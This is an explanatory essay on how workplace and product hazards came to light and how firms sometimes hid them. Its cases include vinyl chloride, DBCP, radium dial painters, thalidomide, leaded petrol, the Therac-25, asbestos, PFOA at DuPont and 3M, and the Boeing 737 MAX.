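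Researchers are still arguing over whether vinyl chloride causes brain cancer, which is more common than angiosarcoma. *Vinyl Chloride* (Sass, Castleman and Wallinga, 2005) describes an industry-funded 1991 study that found 23 deaths from brain and nervous system cancers where 12.8 were expected. Two of the study's four authors took back its conclusion two years later. The Houston Chronicle reported that the chemical makers' association had pressed them to do so, which the lead author denied. Doll had reviewed the evidence in 1988 and played down the risk. He later testified that the association had given £12,000 to his Oxford college in return for the review.

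Sass and colleagues, two of whom worked for campaigning organisations, think the excess of brain cancers is real, and several studies support them. But better diagnosis among company employees could also produce a moderate excess. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer research body, named the brain as a target in 1979 and 1987, but its more recent evaluations treat only the liver cancers as established.

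### What the producers knew before 1974

The legal limit for vinyl chloride in workplace air was 500 parts per million (ppm). In 1959 Dow Chemical found microscopic damage in the livers of rabbits that had repeatedly breathed 200 ppm. A Dow toxicologist wrote to his counterpart at Goodrich that breathing 500 ppm throughout the working week would probably cause "rather appreciable injury". He asked his counterpart to keep this confidential but to use it as he saw fit in Goodrich's operations. He did not mention cancer, but he was warning of harm to the liver 15 years before the Louisville report of liver cancers.

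Maltoni's results reached the manufacturers in late 1972. Rats had developed liver and kidney cancers at 250 ppm, half the level the law allowed for workers. Eight months later, industry representatives met government officials and did not mention the results. Sass and colleagues base this account on historians' work with company documents.

The silence affected what the government's doctors believed. When CDC reported the Louisville deaths in February 1974, it knew that Italian researchers had found tumours in animals, but said the doses were far higher than workers were likely to encounter. That was true of the published experiments, but later that year Falk and colleagues cited Maltoni's unpublished work, which showed angiosarcomas at exposure levels that were "not uncommon" in factories.

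Disclosure in 1972 would have come too late to save the men who died in 1973, because their cancers had been developing for years. But it could have led to earlier checks for liver disease among their colleagues, and newer workers would have had a year or more of lower exposure.

Goodrich was much more open about its employees' deaths. It notified the authorities roughly five weeks after the third death, and *Angiosarcoma of the Liver Following Vinyl Chloride Exposure* (Block, 1974) praised the company for releasing the information "voluntarily and admirably". Goodrich deserves some credit for this, though a company can keep an animal experiment private more easily than a series of deaths that families, surgeons and pathologists already know about.

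In 1974 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates American workplaces, proposed cutting the limit on vinyl chloride exposure from 500 ppm to 1 ppm. Manufacturers said this was impossible, and a study they paid for put the cost at more than $25 billion. The new limit took effect in April 1975 and survived a legal challenge (Environmental Law Reporter, *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld*). Within the year one manufacturer announced a sealed process that kept almost all the gas in. It patented the process and licensed it to competitors at a profit. Nearly every American plant met the limit in under two years, while sales kept growing. Landrigan wrote in 1997 that new cases among PVC workers had almost disappeared.

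### DBCP and the missing children

Unlike a tumour, infertility may not bring a patient to a doctor, and a couple without children can easily assume that the problem is theirs alone. Farmers had used dibromochloropropane (DBCP), a pesticide that kills worms in the soil, for over 20 years when its effect on men's fertility became known in 1977. By the usual account, men at a factory that made it noticed that few of them were fathering children and asked for tests.

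*Male Infertility and Its Causes in Human* reports that 14 of the 25 men tested had few sperm or none. If one man in ten normally had such a result, a group of 25 would include about two or three. A couple could not have noticed this pattern on their own, but a small group of coworkers who knew one another's families could.

The US Environmental Protection Agency banned DBCP the same year. The pesticide also harmed men outside the factories. *Parallel assessment of male reproductive function in workers and wild rats* describes severe damage to sperm production in men on banana plantations where it was used, with permanent infertility in some. *Inhibitors of Testosterone Biosynthetic and Metabolic Activation Enzymes* calls the effect reversible. Both can be right if men with lighter exposure recover.

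### How many carcinogens came to light in workers

Studies of workers have supplied much of what is known about the causes of human cancer, but the usual counts of carcinogens do not show who fell ill first. Loomis, Guha and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying occupational carcinogens*, reviewed the 120 agents that IARC had classed as carcinogenic to humans by 2017. For 59 of them, or 49 per cent, the evidence came at least partly from studies of workers. Twelve of the 59 are whole occupations or industries, such as painting, where nobody had identified the substance responsible. The other 47 make up 39 per cent of the 120.

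An earlier count, in *Listing Occupational Carcinogens* (Siemiatycki, Richardson and colleagues, 2004), was 28 out of 89, or 31 per cent. It included a substance if large numbers of workers had significant exposure to it, so the two figures do not show a rising trend. The paper adds that, until the 1970s, most known human carcinogens were occupational.

These shares partly reflect where researchers can find data. A factory has a list of its workers and sometimes measurements of the air, but there are no such records for a shop's customers. Some hazards also first appeared outside the workforce. For example, doctors linked asbestos to mesothelioma through patients who had only lived near a mine as children.

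Workers' illnesses may also give less warning as factories become cleaner. Doctors suspected many of the known occupational carcinogens before 1950, when exposures were probably high enough to produce clusters that one person could notice. Loomis and colleagues point out that hazardous industries have moved to poorer countries, where exposures now tend to be heaviest and research has large gaps.

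### The healthy-worker effect

The healthy-worker effect biases comparisons between workers and the general population. People who are seriously ill or disabled often cannot get or keep a job, so a workforce should be healthier than the population around it even if the work does some damage. Researchers have known of this effect since 1885, according to *Quantification of the healthy worker effect*, a study of Danish electricians.

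The effect can be large. *The healthy worker effect in US chemical industry workers* covers 114,683 employees, whose death rate was 79 per cent of that expected for people of the same ages. It attributes this mostly to their smoking less. If a chemical had raised their death rate by a quarter, the rate would still have been no higher than expected, since 0.79 × 1.25 is about 0.99.

Doll's study of British gas workers in 1965 shows how to uncover such harm. In these figures, which *Healthy worker effect phenomenon* reproduces, 100 means the national death rate:

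| Exposure to coal gas works' fumes | Death rate |
|---|---|
| Heavy | 105 |
| Intermediate | 90 |
| None | 84 |

The heavily exposed men had only 5 per cent more deaths than expected from national rates. Their unexposed colleagues are a fairer comparison because they had got through the same hiring process. Compared with them, the excess is 25 per cent (105 ÷ 84 = 1.25).

Comparing workers with their colleagues does not remove all the bias, because selection continues after hiring. If a dust makes one worker in five breathless within a few years and those workers leave, the staff with 20 years' service will be people who tolerated it. A study could then find that the workers with the longest exposure are the healthiest.

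Fox and Collier (1976), in *Low mortality rates in industrial cohort studies due to selection for work*, measured both kinds of selection in the British men who had made PVC. They also identified a third influence, how long researchers had followed the men. The effect of selection at hiring fades over time, so a study that stops early will make a workplace look safer than it is. The bias is usually weaker for cancer than for heart and lung disease, because a person who will have cancer in 20 years can pass a medical today.

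### Engineered stone

Silicosis, a scarring of the lungs from breathing silica dust, has long affected miners and now also affects workers who cut, grind and polish engineered stone for kitchen worktops. The stone is made of crushed quartz and resin and is often more than 90 per cent silica, far more than most granite or marble. Customers do not breathe this dust from a finished worktop, so the workers' illnesses mainly reveal a hazard to other workers.

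*Silicosis history* dates the first important series of cases to 2012 in Israel, where many patients were ill enough to be candidates for a lung transplant. Doctors soon found similar clusters in Spain, Italy, Australia and the United States, typically in workers under 35. The disease can get worse quickly even after a person stops the work.

California's health officials have identified more than 321 cases since 2019, according to *Silica Hazards in Engineered Stone Countertop Production*, which describes worker interviews in Los Angeles. Doctors already knew silica was harmful, and they had the Israeli cases to go by. But nearly all the Californian patients are Latino immigrants, often without legal papers and in insecure jobs. Such workers are less likely to have a company doctor or an employer who can keep track of them after they leave, as Goodrich's doctors could in Louisville. They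 also have more to fear from complaining.

*Silicosis Among Engineered Stone Workers in Ontario, Canada* (Abdelsayad, Lau and Tarlo, 2026) describes 20 patients in Canada's first published series, which came 14 years after the Israeli one.

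## When did harm fall on people unlike the inventors?

Producers in the same firm can face different levels of exposure to a hazard, depending on their rank. The U.S. Radium Corporation of Orange, New Jersey, hired young women to paint watch and aircraft instrument dials with its luminous radium paint. Its owners and scientists wore masks and handled radium with tongs behind lead screens, according to HistoryNet. The painters, some only 15, had none of this protection and swallowed radium.

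### The radium dial painters

The company employed as many as 250 painters at its peak, during the First World War. Because the numbers on a watch dial are tiny, supervisors encouraged the women to shape the brush to a fine point with their lips. The women swallowed a little radium each time. *Archival records housed at USTUR support radium dial worker dosimetry* reproduces notes from a government investigator's 1928 interviews with dial painters, which give a day's work as 400 to 500 small watch dials. A woman who pointed her brush only once per dial would have put it in her mouth at least 400 times a day.

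The women later recalled bosses telling them that swallowing radium would make their cheeks rosy. The bosses may have believed it, since many people then thought radium was healthy and drank it in tonics. Painters put the paint on their hair, nails and teeth for fun. The scientists' screens show only that the company knew radium could injure people from outside the body, as it had burned Pierre Curie's skin. Swallowed radium does different damage because the body stores it in bone, as it does calcium.

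Grace Fryer painted dials from 1917 to 1920 and then took another job. In 1924 she went to a dentist, Theodor Blum, who found her jaw wasting away. He had never seen anything like it and immediately suspected the brushes. Because most painters stayed only a few years, many would have left before they fell ill, and the women still at work could look healthy.

Harrison Martland, the county medical examiner, autopsied several painters. In *Some unrecognized dangers in the use and handling of radioactive substances*, Martland, Conlon and Knef (1925) used these autopsies to show that swallowed radium could cause serious illness and death. Radium chemists typically had burns and inflamed skin, so their injuries gave little hint of the damage to the painters' jaws.

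The company's president, Arthur Roeder, had meanwhile asked Cecil Drinker of Harvard to investigate. Harvard School of Public Health's *Deadly occupation, forged report* (2013) says that Drinker, his wife Katherine and their colleague William Castle found radium dust throughout the factory. The painters glowed all over, "even the corsets". Drinker blamed the radium and urged the company to take precautions, but Roeder blamed an infection from outside the factory. He threatened to sue if Drinker published, and Drinker reluctantly agreed not to.

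Roeder also told people that Drinker's report cleared the company, according to Environmental History's *Radium girls*. In April 1925 Alice Hamilton, a Harvard specialist in industrial disease, warned Katherine Drinker that the state's labour department had a copy stating that "every girl is in perfect condition". The company had altered the report's findings before submitting it. The Drinkers then published the original despite the threat. The labour commissioner ordered the company to adopt all their precautions, and the factory closed.

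Sabin von Sochocky, who invented the radium paint, died in November 1928. Wikipedia's *Radium Girls* calls him the 16th known victim of the poisoning. The company's chemist, Edwin Leman, had died three years earlier, so the masks and screens did not fully protect the people who had them. But Blum had recognised the disease in a painter four years before von Sochocky died, so the inventor's death came too late to warn the women who used his paint.

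### Thalidomide

Thalidomide deforms an embryo only if the mother takes it between about the 20th and 42nd days of pregnancy. It damages the ears and face around day 22, the arms around day 24, and the legs by day 28.

An ordinary trial on adults was therefore very unlikely to reveal the harm. If a company gave the drug to 1,000 women and one in 12 became pregnant in a year, about five would be in those three weeks on any given day (1,000 ÷ 12 × 22 ÷ 365 ≈ 5), and some would not know they were pregnant. Their children would be born seven or eight months later, long after a short trial had ended. According to The Conversation, no doctor running trials of thalidomide appears to have connected it with birth deformities.

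The first warning about thalidomide came from the family of an employee at its manufacturer, Chemie Grünenthal. In 1956 the employee took samples home to his pregnant wife, and their daughter was born without ears on Christmas Day (Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*). Sources differ on whether sales began in late 1956 or in 1957. If the girl was born at full term, her mother must have taken the drug in about April 1956, months before either date.

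One child born without ears was not enough to show that thalidomide was to blame, because some children were born with malformations before the drug existed. The father had apparently taken the samples home unofficially, so no trial record connected the drug with the birth. Grünenthal promoted the drug as non-toxic, so families had little reason to suspect it. O&G Magazine's *Making headlines* mentions several other cases among women who took samples before the drug went on sale. These children may have had different malformations, since an embryo exposed two days later could lose its arms instead of its ears. The workers who made the pesticide DBCP discovered their infertility by comparing families. Grünenthal could have similarly listed the people who had taken samples home and asked about their children, but there is no sign that it did.

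The cause emerged in November 1961, when Widukind Lenz, a Hamburg paediatrician, was interviewing the parents of affected children, often with Karl Schulte-Hillen, himself the father of one. Scientific American's *Medical Sleuthing Identified the Dangers of Thalidomide* describes how the mother of a girl born without arms mentioned taking Contergan, the German brand of thalidomide. The next day, another father told Lenz he thought Contergan was the cause. Many other families had not mentioned it, perhaps because a sedative seemed too ordinary to matter.

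Lenz urged Grünenthal to stop making thalidomide. According to the World Socialist Web Site (2012), a partisan source, the company withdrew the drug a few days later only because health officials threatened a ban. In 2012 its chief executive apologised for almost 50 years of silence towards the victims and attributed that silence to shock (IBTimes UK's *Thalidomide Maker Apologises After 50 Years*).

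### Leaded petrol

The makers of leaded petrol fell ill early and visibly, but this did little to protect the public. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley's team at General Motors discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stopped petrol from "knocking", or burning unevenly in an engine. When a filling station sold the first tank of leaded petrol in February 1923, Midgley was in bed with severe lead poisoning, according to Smithsonian Magazine.

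In October 1924, workers making the additive at a Standard Oil refinery in Bayway, New Jersey, became violent and snatched at imaginary insects. Five died within a week. *ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005) gives figures for three plants that total at least 19 deaths, while The Conversation reports 17. Midgley told reporters that the workers had been careless, then poured the liquid over his hands and sniffed a bottle of it for a minute. This showed only that brief exposure did not make him ill immediately, and he already knew from his own illness that longer contact could.

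New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales, and the companies replied that motorists met the additive only in diluted form. The doses were indeed very different, as Time pointed out, because the dead men had handled liquid 1,000 times more concentrated than the mixture in petrol. Their deaths proved that large doses killed, but did not show what small doses would do over many years.

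A government committee of six medical experts studied people who worked in garages and filling stations and found some damage to their red blood cells but no obvious poisoning. In January 1926 it reported "no good grounds" for a ban on leaded gasoline. It warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and said that research must continue.

The committee's estimate of public exposure came from a laboratory test by Ethyl, the company that sold the additive. The test found that 70 per cent of the lead stayed in the engine and another 15 per cent went into its oil, which left 15 per cent for the air. But the engine had run for only 1,000 hours. Lead builds up mostly at first, so a car would later release much more. One committee member put the average exposure from traffic at 0.02 micrograms per cubic metre of air. A government survey of three cities in 1961 found 1.4 to 25 micrograms,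 or 70 to 1,250 times as much. (Kovarik gives the survey's figures in milligrams, but that must be a slip.)

For the next 40 years the industry paid for most of the research. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, had volunteers eat or breathe lead and argued that it was harmless below 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults and 60 for children. In the mid-1970s the average for American children under six was 16.5, well below Kehoe's threshold but above the 10 that doctors considered lead poisoning in a child by the early 1990s.

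The psychiatrist Herbert Needleman showed why the lower level mattered. In the 1970s he and his colleagues collected teeth from 2,500 schoolchildren, because teeth record past exposure better than blood does. Children with more lead in their teeth did worse on every measure of school performance, even after the researchers allowed for social background and other differences. Unlike the frenzy at Bayway, this harm was not something a parent or doctor could have detected in one child.

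The United States began reducing lead in petrol in 1975, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution rules. By 1996 the average lead level in children's blood had fallen to 3.6 micrograms per decilitre. The Nation (2000) estimates that 68 million young American children were exposed to toxic levels of lead from petrol between 1927 and 1987.

### The Therac-25

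The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Only 11 were installed, but they gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987. Nobody officially investigated the accidents, so *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs them from lawsuits and regulators' files.

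The machine treated patients with either electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed an electron beam about 100 times as strong, because a filter absorbed most of the output before it reached the patient. A turntable moved the right parts into the beam's path. On an earlier model, the Therac-20, mechanical and electrical safeguards blocked the beam if the parts were in the wrong place. AECL left many of these safeguards out of the newer machine and relied on software instead.

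In June 1985 a woman in Marietta, Georgia, felt intense heat during radiation treatment and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician said that was impossible. The woman lost the use of her arm, and the hospital's physicist later estimated that she had received one or two doses of 150 to 200 gray, when a normal dose was about 2 gray.

| Accident | AECL's response |
|---|---|
| Marietta, June 1985 | Told the physicist that the fault he suspected was impossible |
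| Hamilton, Ontario, July 1985 | Blamed a switch, changed the design and claimed it was at least 100,000 times safer |
| Yakima, Washington, December 1985 | Wrote that neither the machine nor its operator could have caused the injury |
| Tyler, Texas, March 1986 | Called an overdose impossible and suggested an electrical problem |
| Tyler, April 1986 | Confirmed a software fault after the hospital showed how to produce it |
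| Yakima, January 1987 | Found a second software fault |

AECL told the hospitals in Yakima and Tyler that it knew of no similar injuries, although Hamilton had reported one in July 1985. The Yakima staff trusted AECL's claim about the new design, so they looked for other causes, even X-raying the patient's heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes on her skin.

The first accident at Tyler began when an operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons and quickly corrected it. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software did not detect corrections completed in that time. The machine put the turntable in the electron position but kept the much stronger X-ray beam. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It also showed a dose far below the one prescribed, because the beam had overwhelmed the sensors. The operator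 was used to harmless interruptions, so she pressed the key to continue. She could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. The beam struck him a second time as he was getting up to find help. He died five months later.

AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day but could not reproduce the malfunction. The hospital began using it again on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made and corrected the same mistake, the malfunction recurred, and the patient died within three weeks.

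This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They found that the fault depended on typing speed and practised until they could reproduce it at will. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him to type faster. The engineers knew the software better than the operator, but they did not use it the way she did.

The 1987 accident had a different cause. A counter in the software returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the software then skipped its check of the turntable's position. If the operator pressed "set" at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong position. In February 1987 American and Canadian regulators had AECL tell hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment, and AECL later added safeguards that worked independently of the software.

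### Why the producers missed these harms

Some harms, like the birth defects thalidomide caused, cannot appear in the producers' bodies. Lead does harm adults, but a developing brain is more sensitive to it. Kovarik writes that nearly all research on lead poisoning concerned adults until the 1970s.

Within days of the first death at Bayway, it was clear that the additive had poisoned the refinery workers. But their doses were so heavy that the public's exposure seemed trivial by comparison. The workers' poisoning could have been a guide to the public's risk only if researchers had also followed people with much lower exposure for many years, as the 1926 committee wanted.

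Differences in use are easier to overcome, because a tester can copy what users do. AECL said it had tested the Therac-25 software for 2,700 hours, but when questioned, it explained that it meant hours of use. Fuses on a Therac-20 at the University of Chicago blew as often as three times a week whenever new students began using it, and then not at all for months. The physicist Frank Borger traced the failures to the students' unusual ways of correcting their entries, which triggered the same fault as at Tyler. The older machine's safeguards kept the beam off, so nobody was hurt. Google's employees also used Buzz differently from the public, but in their case the difference was in their contacts.

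Some people recognised the harm but lacked the authority to make a company act. A review on the Marxists Internet Archive of Claudia Clark's history of the radium dial painters describes how a health officer, Lenore Young, documented five suspicious cases, two of them fatal. She reported them to the state's labour department, saying she lacked the time and resources to do more, and later admitted fearing that the company would stop cooperating on other complaints. She also asked to meet Katherine Wiley of the New Jersey Consumers' League, a campaigning group, and told her that the authorities were hesitating. The federal labour department began its own investigation in 1924 but had no power to stop a harmful process. Five former painters who sued the company testified in early 1928, and the company asked to postpone the case until September (EBSCO's *Radium Girls*). Many other workers received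 nothing, partly because their illnesses were harder to trace to the paint, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School.

In 1943 Randolph Byers, a doctor, found behaviour problems in 20 children who had had lead poisoning. Lead industry officials offered him research money, then threatened to sue him when he refused it, and the research did not continue.

Hospitals using the Therac-25 had more expertise than the painters but knew little about one another's accidents. American law required manufacturers to report serious injuries but did not require hospitals to do so until 1990, so users heard about the overdoses mostly by word of mouth. When users complained about this at a meeting in 1986, a representative of AECL, the manufacturer, replied that the company did not wish to spread rumours.

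## When did producers hide what they had seen among their own staff?

After one hospital had reported an injury from the Therac-25, AECL told two others that it knew of no similar injuries. An outsider can rarely tell whether the person making such a statement is lying or never saw the report. Internal papers can sometimes settle the question, and lawsuits and official inquiries have released many from asbestos manufacturers, the chemical companies 3M and DuPont, and the aircraft maker Boeing.

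Secrecy is deliberate when people who know of a finding and could disclose it decide to keep it inside the firm. A warning stalls when someone in the firm raises it but nobody with the power to act takes it up. The findings below stayed inside the firms for periods ranging from about one year to 43 years.

| Finding | Known inside | Known outside | Mainly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos firms were keeping a lung disease out of their trade magazine | 1935 | By 1978 | Secrecy |
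| A chemical used to make Teflon had passed from a DuPont worker to her unborn child | 1981 | 2001 | Secrecy |
| A Boeing pilot took over 10 seconds to react to a software fault | 2012 | After the 2019 crash | Stalled warning |
| A cockpit warning did not work on most Boeing 737 MAX aircraft | 2017 | After the 2018 crash | Secrecy |

### Asbestos

In 1935 the editor of *Asbestos*, a trade magazine, asked Sumner Simpson, president of the asbestos products maker Raybestos, for permission to publish an article on asbestosis. "Always you have requested that for certain obvious reasons we publish nothing," she wrote, and added that she had respected his wishes. The exchange appears in a 1978 press article reproduced by Common Dreams (2024).

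Five days later, on 1 October, Simpson wrote to Vandiver Brown, a lawyer at the largest asbestos company, Johns-Manville. He praised the magazine for being "very decent" and thought that the less anyone said about asbestos, the better. A longer excerpt in *Five Decades of Deceit*, a law firm's collection of such letters, includes his remark that British trade magazines had already published several articles on asbestosis and dust control. So he was glad that the magazine's American readers would not see information he knew was already in print.

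Medical readers could already learn about the disease from a January 1928 editorial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, and American and Canadian insurers had begun refusing to cover asbestos workers, according to *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*. The firms' silence mattered most for people who did not read medical journals, including the workers breathing the dust.

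The companies also influenced medical research. In November 1936 nine of them agreed to pay the Saranac Laboratory in New York State about $5,000 a year for experiments. According to the podcast Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making, the contract gave the companies ownership of the results, which they would publish only "if deemed desirable". The podcast features lawyers who sue asbestos firms, so its account needs checking against the documents.

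The podcast reports that in 1943 the laboratory's researcher, Gardner, found malignant tumours in 9 of 11 mice that had breathed asbestos dust, or 82 per cent, compared with about 19 per cent of other mice. It calls this a 16-fold increase, but its figures work out to about fourfold. Gardner himself recommended leaving cancer out of the report. He may have distrusted a result from 11 mice, or known that his sponsors would not accept it.

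Two letters in an online archive show how the arrangement worked. In 1948 the asbestos company Keasbey & Mattison thanked Brown for a copy of the laboratory's report on asbestosis and for his comments on it (ToxicDocs (1948)). Brown also invited the writer to lunch in the Johns-Manville boardroom. In October 1949 another correspondent asked him whether he had heard when or where the report would appear (ToxicDocs (1949)). Brown, a company lawyer, had circulated a medical study among firms whose workers had the disease, and it was still unpublished a year later. The 1949 letter does not prove that he was holding the report back, and its writer may have wanted it published.

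### PFOA at DuPont and 3M

PFAS are a large family of chemicals that repel oil and water and hardly break down. From 1951 DuPont used one of them, PFOA, to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. 3M made the PFOA, which both companies called C8.

Much of what the companies knew about PFOA became public because the lawyer Robert Bilott obtained their documents while suing DuPont. *The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) examines all 39 documents in one collection, dated 1961 to 2006. Because the collection comes from one side's lawyer, it may leave out papers that favour the companies, but it establishes what DuPont had in writing. In 1961 DuPont's chief toxicologist reported that related substances enlarged rats' livers even at low doses and told staff to handle them "with extreme care". By 1970 a company document called C8 (PFOA) highly toxic when inhaled.

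In 1978 DuPont's physician, Y. L. Power, reviewed the records of 31 exposed workers. He was "disturbed" to find that about 60 per cent had borderline raised results on liver tests, although he did not consider the results clinically significant and thought the group too small to prove anything. Staff who worked near Teflon had nearly four times as many raised results as staff elsewhere. DuPont then had two laboratories assess the tests. Both found the same trend but defined "normal" differently. The company chose the more permissive definition and decided there was no conclusive evidence that the work had caused a health problem.

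If one laboratory counts any liver test result above 40 as raised and the other counts only those above 55, a worker who scores 50 is classed as abnormal by the first and healthy by the second. Comparing exposed with unexposed workers is more informative because the same cut-off applies to both groups.

3M did publish some of its findings. In 1980 its medical director reported raised levels of fluorine-based chemicals in the blood of the company's workers, but concluded that they had caused no ill health. Other scientists could learn that the chemicals were building up in workers' bodies, but not what the companies found the following year.

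In 1980 the companies issued a questionnaire about workers' pregnancies. Of eight pregnancies among exposed DuPont workers (the campaign group EWG counts seven children), two resulted in babies with birth defects. One baby had eye defects and a single nostril, and the other had defects of the eye and tear duct. A third baby had PFAS in its umbilical cord blood. 3M had also found eye changes in the fetuses of pregnant rats.

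Two eye defects among eight pregnancies, after similar results in rats, were a good reason to examine more births and tell the women, though this was too few cases to prove that PFOA was the cause. If about 3 in 100 babies normally have a serious defect, two or more in a group of eight would occur by chance about once in 45 groups.

DuPont presented moving women away from C-8 as a precaution, and Gaber and colleagues found that it did not tell staff about the birth defects. In April 1981 it told employees that it knew of "no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 at DuPont". DuPont may have believed this at the time, since an exhibit list from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2016) dates the proposal for a study of pregnancies to 13 April and a memo on blood analysis to 14 May. But Gaber and colleagues found no sign that the company corrected the statement.

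The women still needed this information after they changed jobs. EPA later estimated that the body takes about 4.4 years to clear half its PFOA. At that rate, a woman whom DuPont moved in 1981 would still have had about 85 per cent of her PFOA a year later, when she might have been deciding whether to become pregnant.

Chemical companies in the United States must tell EPA immediately if they obtain information that reasonably supports a conclusion of substantial risk. In its memorandum on the case, EPA (2013) says that by 15 June 1981 DuPont had the evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta. In 1997 the agency asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA, and DuPont left the 1981 results out of its reply. EPA received them from Bilott on 6 March 2001.

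People outside the plant were exposed too. DuPont knew by 1987 that PFOA in the drinking water of nearby homes exceeded its own safety guideline of 1 part per billion. Customers of one water utility learned in 2000 that their water contained PFOA, and were given DuPont's assurance that its guidelines protected them. Blood tests of 12 local people, which Bilott sent to EPA in 2004, found PFOA levels of 15.7 to 128 parts per billion, 3 to 26 times the national average.

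EPA alleged eight violations. For the pregnancy results alone, the largest possible penalty was a fixed sum for every day of silence:

5,709 days × $25,000 + 1,495 days × $27,500 = $183,837,500

EPA doubted that it could win this much. DuPont was ready to argue that the results only confirmed animal data it had already submitted. If a judge had decided that DuPont's silence did not directly disrupt EPA's work, the penalty under the agency's own policy would have dropped to about $6.1 million. A five-year limit on penalties could have reduced the maximum to $16.6 million.

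In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend another $6.25 million on environmental projects. EPA (2005) called it the largest civil administrative penalty it had obtained under any federal environmental law. DuPont admitted no liability and said it had interpreted the reporting rules differently from EPA, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005).

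An honest disagreement about what the company had to report to a regulator does not explain why it gave its own employees an incomplete reason for moving them. Gaber and colleagues also found that executives wanted one 1994 memo destroyed. The evidence of deliberate secrecy is therefore strong, although whoever was responsible for the 1997 omission may not have known about a 16-year-old file.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

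The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if a sensor showed too high an angle of attack. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

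The most detailed account of what Boeing knew is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after collecting about 600,000 pages of records. In 2012 two Boeing pilots tried an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator. One reacted in about four seconds, the time assumed in guidance from the regulator, the FAA. The other took more than 10 seconds and found the result "catastrophic", the FAA's term for a failure likely to kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

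On 1 November 2012 an engineer emailed both pilots to ask whether training would make crews quick enough. If not, Boeing could assume that some pilots would be too slow and rate the fault as catastrophic. Boeing kept the lower rating, which did not require a second sensor. From 2015 to 2018 it repeated the 10-second result in six internal documents. At least four employees authorised to act on the FAA's behalf worked on these documents or received copies. No rule required Boeing to tell the FAA about the result, and the committee found no evidence that any of these employees did.

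The warning also failed to reach the managers in charge. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the 737 MAX programme, told the committee they had not known about the 10-second result. Teal said he had approved a more powerful version of MCAS in 2016 without knowing that it relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. After two fatal crashes, both men had a motive to deny knowing. But a company trying to hide the result would probably not have repeated it in six documents, so Boeing more likely failed to pass the warning on than hid it. Other engineers asked about faulty sensors in 2015 and repeated activations in 2016, and colleagues assured them that pilots would cope.

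Boeing was more deliberate about how it described MCAS. According to the minutes of a June 2013 meeting, calling it a "new function" could lead to more FAA scrutiny and more pilot training. The staff decided to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and a Boeing employee who represented the FAA agreed.

On 30 March 2016 Teal and Leverkuhn approved the more powerful version of MCAS. Hours later, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed the FAA to ask whether Boeing could remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not say whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. Either way, the request kept knowledge of MCAS from airline pilots, but Forkner's email alone does not show that he was hiding the redesign.

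The evidence of secrecy is clearest for an alert that should have warned pilots when the 737 MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing found that the alert did not work on more than 80 per cent of the aircraft. It planned to wait until 2020 to fix the problem, and drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. A year later Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked. Under FAA rules the alert was not essential for safe flight, but it would have warned crews that one of the sensors might be wrong.

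### Why firms kept quiet

A company that told workers they were ill risked lawsuits and the cost of replacing them. Charles Roemer, a former employee of the asbestos firm Unarco, testified about a meeting with Johns-Manville's leaders in the early 1940s. Either Lewis Brown, Johns-Manville's president, or his brother Vandiver called Unarco's managers fools for telling employees they had asbestosis. Roemer asked whether Brown would let such men work until they dropped dead. "Yes. We save a lot of money that way," Brown replied, according to Baron & Budd, a law firm that represents asbestos victims. This is one man's memory, but it gives a plausible motive for hiding the diagnoses. Unarco's practice shows that an asbestos firm could choose to tell its workers.

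Settlements could discourage later claims too. "The Less Said About Asbestos, the Better," from *Asbestos: A Conspiracy 4,500 Years in the Making*, describes a 1929 lawsuit in which 11 workers shared a $30,000 settlement that barred their lawyer from taking any more asbestos cases.

Delay can also be profitable when a penalty comes decades later. DuPont took in about $1 billion a year from products that involved PFOA, so its $16.5 million settlement with EPA equalled about six days' revenue from them. Personal injury settlements for more than 3,500 people reached $670.7 million in 2017, but by then a manager who had kept quiet in 1981 would probably have retired.

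Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each 737 MAX if the FAA required simulator training for pilots who already flew the previous model. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and had options on 191 more, so the promise could have cost Boeing from $200 million to nearly $400 million. Boeing was also hurrying to compete with the Airbus A320neo.

Rivals do not always expose one another's hazards. The asbestos companies all sold products made from the same mineral, so bad news about one company's product would have hurt them all. Nine of them jointly paid for research and controlled its results. Vinyl chloride manufacturers later kept quiet about Maltoni's animal tests in much the same way. DuPont, a customer of 3M, exchanged toxicity results with it, but neither company told EPA about the babies.

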